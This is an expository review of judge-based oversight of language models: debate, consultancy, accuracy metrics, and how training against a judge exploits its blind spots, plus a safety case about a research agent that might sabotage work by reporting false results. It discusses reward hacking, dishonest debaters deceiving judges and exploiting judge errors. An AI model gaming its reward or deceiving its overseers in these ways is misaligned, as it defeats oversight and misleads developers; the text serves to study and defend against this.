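# Judge Accuracy on Fixed Transcripts and the Exploitability of Judges Under Training

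## Testing a judge on fixed transcripts

Developers of large language models often need to evaluate answers that no program can check, such as summaries, arguments or plans for experiments. They ask a person or a second model, called the judge, whether each answer is right. The judge often knows less than the model it evaluates, and research on how to supervise systems despite this gap is called scalable oversight.

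Researchers usually test a judge by collecting transcripts whose correct answers they already know, having the judge rule on each, and reporting the share of correct verdicts. This share is called static accuracy because the transcripts existed before anyone trained a model for the judge's approval. Developers may then use the same judge's verdicts as the reward for training a model. If a judge is right on 85% of test transcripts, how much can a developer infer about how well it will work as a source of reward?

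### How a verdict becomes a reward

The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. In reinforcement learning from a judge's score, the policy generates answers, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. This process then repeats. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model trained to predict how people would rate or rank outputs.

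Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring loop and trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other, compared with the probabilities a frozen copy of the starting model gives them. The judge influences training through the choice of pairs.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to one prompt and grades each against its neighbours. An answer with reward *r* gets the advantage

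$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

and the update pushes its probability up or down accordingly. A judge that gives every answer in the group the same verdict leaves all the advantages at zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Two more terms recur in the experiments. In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game and trains on the outcomes, as AlphaZero did with Go. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a mechanical check replaces the judge, either by comparing the answer with a reference answer or by running hidden tests. RLVR works only where such a check exists, mostly in mathematics, code and puzzles. People who study judges also favour these tasks, because a check that the judge never sees can reveal when the judge is wrong.

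### Debate and consultancy

Debate came into AI safety as a way to train models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the agents train through self-play, with the judge's decision providing the reward. After training, the developer can use an agent's opening answer without running the rest of the debate.

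Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this one line of argument, chosen by opponents who each had reason to attack the other's weakest point, and not the full list of considerations for and against each place. The hope for debate depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call empirical, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

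Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problems in the class P on its own. If one agent can give it evidence to check, it can solve those in NP. With two opposed agents who alternate for a polynomial number of rounds, optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length. The theorem guarantees only that for each such problem, one can choose a judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. It doesn't cover judges with systematic errors, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may judge arguments by their prior beliefs.

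The standard comparison for debate is consultancy, in which one model or person argues before the judge with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed their version in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) as a worst case of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, so the judge started from even odds. Khan and colleagues used the same split in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In "open" consultancy, the consultant instead argues for its own answer. Debate also has an open form, in which a proposer offers an answer and a critic comments on it or attacks it.

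### What the measures count

A judge that accepts or rejects answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Answer is wrong** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts in the TP and TN cells. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. The false rejection rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

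The F1 score combines two quantities for one class of answers. For the correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that really are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 is their harmonic mean,

$$F1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which, as *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains, stays low whenever either of the two is low. One can compute a second F1 for the wrong answers, with rejection in the place of acceptance. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

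The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells at once:

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate}) \cdot \sqrt{\frac{\text{correct} \cdot \text{wrong}}{\text{accepted} \cdot \text{rejected}}}$$

Recall here is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the words under the root stand for the numbers of correct, wrong, accepted and rejected answers. The coefficient runs from −1 to +1. According to *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020), +1 means perfect prediction and 0 means prediction no better than chance.

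When a judge returns a score or a probability, the number of answers it accepts depends on the threshold the developer sets. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer scores higher than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

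A trainer may learn almost nothing useful from a judge's accuracy alone, especially when most answers in the test set are correct. Suppose 850 of 1,000 answers are correct and three judges are each 85% accurate.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted / rejected | 850 / 0 | 730 / 120 | 700 / 150 |
| Wrong answers accepted / rejected | 150 / 0 | 30 / 120 | 0 / 150 |
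| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 14% | 18% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Judge A accepts every answer, so it would produce no update under GRPO and is worthless as a source of reward. Its 85% accuracy is just the share of correct answers in the set. Judge B rewards one wrong answer in five. Judge C never rewards a wrong answer but rejects about one correct answer in six. Macro-F1 and MCC separate Judge A from the other two, but the table doesn't show which 30 wrong answers Judge B accepts. Those answers might have nothing in common, or they might all share a presentation trick that a policy could learn to reproduce.

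### People as judges

The first careful tests of debate with human judges found that it did not help them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They hired 14 experienced writers to argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters, with one to three short extracts from the story as evidence. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, each had 90 seconds with the story and the supporting material, then 30 more to choose an answer.

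The extracts made workers more accurate, but adding arguments to them did not help further. About half of the questions had a wrong option that met both of the researchers' tests for a good distractor. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts added, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments together. The time limit probably does not explain this result, because Parrish and colleagues varied it between 60 and 120 seconds in pilot runs and saw almost no difference.

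Workers in this study were also somewhat more likely to pick an answer when its argument was longer, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, and each additional extract added 4.2 points. Arguments for correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so the judges slightly favoured a feature that carried no information about which answer was correct. This preference has little effect on accuracy over a fixed set of arguments where length favours neither side, but a policy trained for these workers' approval would earn more reward by writing longer arguments.

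In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttal by paying writers to attack the existing arguments. A selected group of 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. With a mild incentive to abstain, they answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.5% wrongly when they saw only the story and the extracts. With arguments and counter-arguments, the figures were 72.2% and 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it faded when the researchers penalized wrong answers more heavily. Under the mild incentive, judges who had read the arguments were also confidently wrong more often.

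Michael and colleagues got the opposite result from the same family of questions, after changing several things at once. Their judges could not open the story at all and saw only what the debaters quoted from it. The debaters were people too, most of them from New York University's debate team. Judges could put questions to them and could prolong the session for as many rounds as they liked. There was no clock, but there was a price. After *t* decisions to continue, a judge who gave probability *p* to the correct answer scored

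$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

The maximum score is 0, and a judge who ended the session immediately and declared even odds would score −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from extracting the whole story from the debaters piece by piece.

Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers put the practical ceiling on accuracy at about 92.5%, because some of the questions were arguable. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Judges were also scored on the probabilities they reported, and averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. Despite their 74% accuracy in consultancies, they would have scored better there by declaring even odds at the start. Even in debates, when judges claimed at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

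Michael and colleagues name three differences that may explain the contrast with the earlier null results. Debaters had more reason to avoid claims that an opponent could refute, because another round was always possible. Judges could ask about what confused them. And a judge who can skim the story for 90 seconds may learn more from skimming than from the arguments, whereas a judge who cannot see it relies entirely on the debaters. Because of this third difference, they warn that the accuracy figures from the two sets of experiments are not comparable.

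The study also ran the same protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, using human judges from the same pool. Accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, not significantly different from each other or from the human sessions. But dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, whereas judges were right in 87% of cases against a dishonest GPT-4. This was better than the 74% they managed when GPT-4 argued for the truth, because its clumsy lies gave it away. The judges' accuracy on false arguments was thus about 60% or 87% depending on who wrote them, so it makes little sense to treat such a figure as a fixed property of the judge.

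None of these judges had a prior opinion on the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studies the harder case of people who already hold views, using factual claims about COVID-19. Among judges whose prior views matched the scientific consensus, 22.9% of judgments went from right to wrong after a consultancy and 8.6% after a debate. This is evidence that debate helps protect people against a single persuasive speaker, at least when their initial views are correct.

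### Weaker models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and a training run needs many verdicts, so later work moved to model judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage over consultancy in that work was smaller than in the hidden-story experiments, and weak or absent where the judge could see all the material. On this reading, debate succeeded earlier partly because it showed the judge hidden evidence, and checking an argument when all the evidence is visible takes a different skill.

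Elasky and colleagues studied that second skill. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic decides for itself whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the full problem and proposed answer. The baseline, open consultancy, removes the critic. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning on coloured grids. Ground truth came from hidden tests for the programming problems and exact target grids for the puzzles.

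They reported macro-F1 because the share of correct answers differed between settings and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree with the proposer. Accuracy would have overstated the performance of a judge that always gave the same verdict, as Judge A does in the table above.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solve rate alone, debater / judge | Change in macro-F1, debate over consultancy (95% interval) |
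|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (−3.4 to 3.1) |

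Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in two. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its false rejection rate barely changed. Elasky and colleagues consider false positives the right error to reduce, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

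Models were better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this doesn't explain why only three succeeded. Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition. First, the critic must be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. The critic was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pairing, and the two were level in the smaller Qwen pairing. Second, the judge must check the critic's claims. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it had done so in 78% to 100% of cases, whatever the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% under debate. With a critic in the transcript, it tended to summarize the dispute and stop checking.

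There are only five pairings, and the paper presents the condition as a hypothesis. Neither part of the condition held in either unsuccessful pairing, so the data do not show whether one part would be enough by itself.

The size of the benefit also depended on the judge model and its prompt. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the 35B judge with the 122B model, on the same transcripts and with the original prompt, reduced it to 3.3 points. In both cases the gain shrank because consultancy scores rose while debate scores stayed roughly the same. Much of the apparent effect of debate therefore reflected room for improvement in one judge under one set of instructions.

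Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of rebuttal changed almost no verdicts. Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts at test time and do not study whether rebuttals help during training. Throughout their work, they measured the quality of reward labels without training anything on them, and they acknowledge that better labels do not guarantee a policy that improves or stays robust.

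### How hard anyone had pushed on these judges

In the other studies, too, nobody had updated a model's weights using the judges' verdicts before measuring how often the judges were right.

Some participants did have reason to adapt. Writers in the single-turn study earned ten cents each time a judge chose their argument for a correct answer and fifty cents when the answer was wrong, and they could see how their earlier arguments had fared before writing more. The debaters of Michael and colleagues competed on a leaderboard and met to discuss sessions that had gone wrong. But that study had 413 sessions over about six months, while a reinforcement learning run can submit many thousands of answers to its judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a dishonest strategy that defeats debate might exist without their debaters having found it. If so, the 84% accuracy partly reflects mistakes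 by the dishonest debaters. They wrote that researchers would have to put more optimization pressure on the debaters to find out.

The small experiment in the original debate paper came closest to doing so, with search in place of training. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to identify a digit from six of its nonzero pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when those pixels were picked at random, as they were in training. They then froze the judge and had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had committed to in advance. Both programs had full access to the judge and tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

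The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, so the judge was far more reliable when opposing players chose the pixels than when the pixels were random. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread across the digits, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which meant the honest side couldn't point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

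## What training against a judge changes

If the dishonest player in the MNIST experiment could pick which false digit to argue for, and learned from its wins, it would soon argue mostly for 8s and 9s. The judge's share of correct verdicts would then fall, even though the judge had not changed, because it would face its weakest cases more often. The same can happen when a developer uses a judge's verdicts as a training reward.

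### The argument

Write π(*y*) for the probability that a policy π gives output *y* in answer to some prompt. Let *c*(*y*) be 1 if the judge's verdict on *y* is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The judge's accuracy on the policy's outputs is then

$$A(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, c(y)$$

Static accuracy estimates this average for the starting policy π₀, which produced the test transcripts and usually has not been trained for the judge's approval. An output that π₀ almost never produces has almost no weight in the average, so the judge's verdict on it hardly affects the result.

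The argument next assumes that the judge has a blind spot, which is a kind of output that is rare under π₀ and that the judge reliably misjudges. This assumption is easy to satisfy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examined a judge model with a static accuracy of 97.9% on mathematics answers. When the submitted answer was only an opening brace, the judge marked it correct on 63% of problems.

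Finally, training makes whatever the judge rewards more common. The algorithm that updates the policy uses only the judge's verdict or score, so it reinforces a wrong answer that the judge accepts just as it reinforces a correct one. As the policy puts more probability on such wrong answers, *A*(π) can end up far below *A*(π₀), even though *c*(*y*) stays the same for every output.

The premises show only that accuracy *can* fall. Training also makes correct answers that the judge accepts more likely, and the premises don't determine whether these will gain more probability than the incorrect answers it accepts.

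### A blind spot that holds 0.5% of outputs

Suppose a judge scores every answer and accepts the high-scoring ones. It is right about everything except a blind spot, which contains 0.5% of the starting policy's outputs. These outputs are wrong, but the judge scores them above every correct answer.

This judge's static accuracy is 99.5%. A test of 200 transcripts will contain one case from the blind spot on average, and 37% of such tests will contain none. Even a tester who finds the error has little reason to think it matters more than any other.

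A developer can use the judge to choose among outputs with best-of-*N* sampling, which draws *N* outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The selected output comes from the blind spot whenever at least one of the *N* draws falls there. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995^*N*, which is 39% for best-of-100 and 92% for best-of-500.

Training that updates the policy's weights usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The standard measure of this movement is the KL divergence,

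$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and, with natural logarithms, comes in units called nats. The usual objective in RLHF is the average score minus β times this divergence, so a small β lets the policy move further. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the known solution, in which the best policy reweights the starting policy by an exponential of the score *r*:

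$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all outputs outside the blind spot have the same score and those inside it score higher by Δ. The blind spot's share of the trained policy's outputs is then

$$q = \frac{0.005\, e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.005\, e^{\Delta/\beta} + 0.995}$$

| Optimization against the judge | Outputs in the blind spot | Judge's accuracy |
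|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Best-of-100 | 39% | 61% |
| Best-of-500 | 92% | 8% |
| Training, Δ/β = 2 | 4% | 96% |
| Training, Δ/β = 5.3 | 50% | 50% |
| Training, Δ/β = 8 | 94% | 6% |

Making the blind spot rarer gives only limited protection against training, because the reweighting is exponential. If 0.05% of outputs fell in the blind spot before training, a tester would need 2,000 transcripts to expect one case, but the ratio Δ/β at which half of the outputs fall in the blind spot would rise only from 5.3 to 7.6.

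The size of Δ also matters, and accuracy doesn't measure it. A second judge might also be wrong about 0.5% of outputs but give those outputs scores scattered among those of correct answers. It would do as well on the test as the first judge, but best-of-500 would have no particular tendency to pick its errors.

### Defining exploitability

Let π_K be the policy that a given training or selection method produces when it optimizes for the judge's approval and moves at most *K* nats from π₀. The judge's exploitability under that method, at that budget, is the drop in its accuracy:

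$$\text{Ex}(K) = A(\pi_0) - A(\pi_K)$$

The value is negative if the judge is more accurate on the trained policy's outputs than it was before. If training continues until the judge accepts nearly every output, *A*(π_K) is close to the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Low accuracy then means that most of the policy's answers are wrong but accepted.

One can also ask how badly any policy within the same budget could make the judge perform:

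$$\text{Worst}(K) = A(\pi_0) - \min_{\pi:\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_0) \le K} A(\pi)$$

Worst(*K*) is at least as large as Ex(*K*), and often much larger. The policy that minimizes the judge's accuracy may produce many correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects, which no policy optimized for reward would do. It can also use all of the allowed divergence to move outputs into the blind spot, whereas a real method uses some of it on other changes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence of best-of-*N* from the starting policy as ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 3.6 nats for *N* = 100. In the example, best-of-100 puts 39% of outputs in the blind spot, but a policy designed to target the blind spot could put 78% there within the same 3.6 nats.

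Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can reach any average judge score with no gain in quality, however tight the limit on its KL divergence from the starting policy, if the judge's error gives the score a heavy tail. They define the error as the difference between the judge's score and true quality. The score has a heavy tail if, under the starting policy, the probability of very high scores falls off more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then give a probability of about *c*/*t* to outputs that score above some high threshold *t*, and otherwise behave as before. This raises the average score by about *c*. As *t* grows, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, because a heavy tail means that such outputs were not extremely improbable to begin with.

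Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one family among many that score well, and do not predict that training will find them. They think it more likely that score and KL divergence will grow together. They also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. The result cannot occur when the reward is bounded, as with an accept-or-reject verdict or a mark out of ten. But a bounded reward does not protect against the 0.5% blind spot, where a Δ of a few points is enough if β is small.

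### Why accuracy might hold up anyway

Debate offers one reason to doubt that a policy will exploit the judge. If one debater argues for a wrong answer that the judge would accept on its own, the other gains by pointing out the flaw. The judge then sees the rebuttal as well as the answer, and may reject the answer. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) want a game with an honest equilibrium, meaning that when both debaters play their best strategies, neither could earn more reward by giving a dishonest answer.

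For this to work, the opponent must be able to find the flaw and the judge must respond to it correctly. The first condition can fail with obfuscated arguments, a known problem that Buhl and colleagues discuss. These arguments contain a flaw that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. The second condition can fail too. The gpt-oss judge that Elasky and colleagues studied did less checking of its own when a critic was present. Training also rewards the opponent for winning the same judge's approval, which gives it as much incentive to exploit the judge's errors as to expose them.

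Training against a judge with a blind spot may also produce mostly correct answers, if the policy starts out giving them far more often than answers in the blind spot. Suppose the judge only accepts or rejects, so that an answer in the blind spot earns the same reward as a correct one. Reweighting by reward then multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, and their ratio stays the same. If the policy starts with 80% correct answers and 0.5% in the blind spot, and training continues until the judge accepts every output, 0.6% of outputs will be in the blind spot. On a harder task, where the policy starts with 1% correct answers and the same 0.5% in the blind spot, the figure is 33%. The same judge might therefore work well as a source of reward on easy problems and badly on hard ones.

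Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result in the same direction. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which both are normally distributed. Optimization for the score then selects partly for quality and partly for luck, and the real share of each gain in score is

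$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the judge's error is independent of an answer's true quality and the two have equal variances, half of every gain in the judge's score is real. A developer would be disappointed by the results, but optimizing further would never do harm. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice. It clearly fails where the judge has a blind spot, since the error there is large precisely because the answer is wrong.

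Training may also never exploit a flaw in the judge, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples. Lyu and colleagues found that a policy first exploits the flaw with the highest product of two rates: how often the starting policy produces the pattern and how often the judge accepts it. When they trained an ordinary policy against a judge with known flaws, only 5 of its 76,800 sampled answers matched any of the 14 flawed patterns they tracked, and after 300 training steps the policy had exploited none of those patterns. If the patterns had made up 0.5% of its outputs, it would have sampled them nearly 400 times.

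Some blind spots are much harder for a policy to reach. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find strings of tokens that a reward model scored highly. The starting model gave the best one a log-probability of about −1,340, compared with −5.3 for a blind spot that holds 0.5% of outputs. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the starting model and would gain almost nothing in average score. Being able to construct an input that fools a judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy will learn to produce it. But a longer run samples more outputs, and a policy might approach a rare blind spot gradually if the judge rewards each intermediate step.

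The experiments in the following sections test these three reasons for optimism. Whether each one holds depends on the task, the protocol and the amount of training, so the premises of the argument cannot settle it.

### How quality rises and then falls

The best-known measurements of this process come from Gao and colleagues. Human raters were too expensive to use as ground truth, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy for a proxy's score and measured how the gold model scored the policy's answers.

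At first both scores rose. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. Gao and colleagues took *d* to be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, set the starting policy's gold score to zero, and found that two formulas fitted the gold score well. For best-of-*N* and reinforcement learning respectively, these are

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

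$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients α and β take different values in the two formulas, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β how quickly they shrink. The best-of-*N* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Below zero, the formulas predict that the optimized policy is worse than the initial one.

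The researchers chose the best-of-*N* formula using data up to *N* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results of an experiment that went up to *N* = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

If the proxy's errors were only independent and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising. Independent errors with heavy tails could make it fall. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the tail of the error is heavy enough compared with that of quality, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better might continue to reward length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data were less exploitable. Policy size made little difference, with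 the gold score peaking at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, so it acted like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues report weak evidence for their hypothesis that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, however each reached that loss. This finding favours static tests, but all their proxies belonged to one family of models and learned from one gold model, which probably gave them similar kinds of errors. Judges from different families may have quite different errors at the same accuracy. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) lists several later studies of whether static benchmark scores predict the outcome of training.

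The formulas assume that the developer does not update the judge while the policy trains. Gao and colleagues also used them to calculate that if the developer trained a new proxy on fresh data in each of *k* rounds, with the total distance *d* held fixed, the final gold score would rise by β*d* ln *k*. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up.

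These experiments date from 2022 and used GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for policies that could. The experiments also treated the gold model's scores as a perfect measure of human judgment, so they leave out the errors that human raters make.

Methods that never query a judge during training show a similar pattern. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Performance rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted this curve well. Models with the loosest limits on divergence performed best after a quarter of the training data. DPO also implies a reward for each answer, based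 on how much training has raised the answer's probability. How accurately this reward ranked pairs of answers had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's summaries.

### Small average error and large regret

The results so far come from particular models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the underlying problem is general. They measure a reward model's error as its average squared difference from the true reward, over outputs drawn from the starting policy:

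$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

Like static accuracy, this gives little weight to outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. They then ask how far a method that relies on the reward model can fall short of a good comparison policy, a shortfall they call regret. The answer depends on coverage, *C*, which describes how rare the comparison policy's outputs are under the starting policy. If the comparison policy produces only outputs that make up 0.5% of what the starting policy produces, and in the same proportions, *C* is 1/0.005 = 200. For any method, they show that there is a true reward and a reward model with average error ε² for which

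$$\text{regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A reward model that scores outputs from 0 to 1 and is off by a full point on 0.5% of them has an average squared error of 0.005. With *C* = 200, the bound is 0.25, so even this small error can leave every possible method a quarter of the scale short of the best policy, however much computation it uses. This is the worst case, and the results may be much better with a particular reward model that has the same average error.

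Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-*N* gets worse once *N* passes a critical value. In an experiment on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with *N* and then fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. They also designed a sampling method that stops favoring higher scores beyond a set point, and they prove that its performance does not degrade as *N* grows. The same judge can therefore be exploitable under one method and much less so under another, so the definition of Ex(*K*) has to name the method.

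If more labelled data makes a reward model more reliable, a developer might expect to be able to optimize harder against it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, work out how much harder. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. The developer learns about these rewards only through *M* comparisons between pairs of responses, and a given prompt makes a fraction *p* of all responses relevant. The largest achievable gain over the starting policy is then roughly

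$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}$$

where *K* is the KL budget. The two terms come from separate limits. A policy that moves only *K* nats can't gain more than σ√(2*K*), however good its information. And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the best possible result is to pick the highest of those 2*pM*, and the expected maximum of *n* normal variables grows only as √(2 ln *n*).

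The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, by about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. Optimizing past this budget cannot add to the gain and may reduce it. The theorem only limits the gain, so it doesn't predict the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed.

Aouad and colleagues checked how the peak gain in gold score depends on *M*, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with *M* between 600 and 300,000, and measured each proxy's gain at the best *N* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training set sizes. A curve based on ln *M* did almost as well, at 99.0%, while curves based on √*M* and *M* explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. For the larger proxies, √(ln *M*) fit significantly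 better than all three alternatives. Over the range tested, a 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(ln *M*) by only 40%.

These experiments selected or reweighted a fixed pool of sampled responses without training a policy. Training can move a policy towards outputs that would rarely appear in such a pool, so the law may overestimate how much optimization a given amount of data supports. The paper leaves tests with policy training and human preferences to future work.

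### Claims that need a judge to survive training

Some uses of a judge require only static accuracy. If a researcher uses a judge to grade a model that wasn't trained against it, and whose outputs weren't selected using its verdicts, a test on similar transcripts can measure how accurate the judge is on that model's outputs. Static accuracy is not enough when the verdicts shape the model being judged, as in proposals to make AI systems honest by training them through debate.

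Buhl and colleagues set out in detail what such a proposal would have to show. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and must defend four main claims:

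- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
- In any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low in deployment, because training continues there.
- The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The claim about wrong answers in equilibrium depends most directly on the judge, which in the sketch is a model that simulates human judgment and decides who wins. Buhl and colleagues argue that random errors should average out over training and that the danger is systematic error. The developer must therefore show that systematic error is limited both in human judgments relative to the truth and in the simulated judge relative to human judgments.

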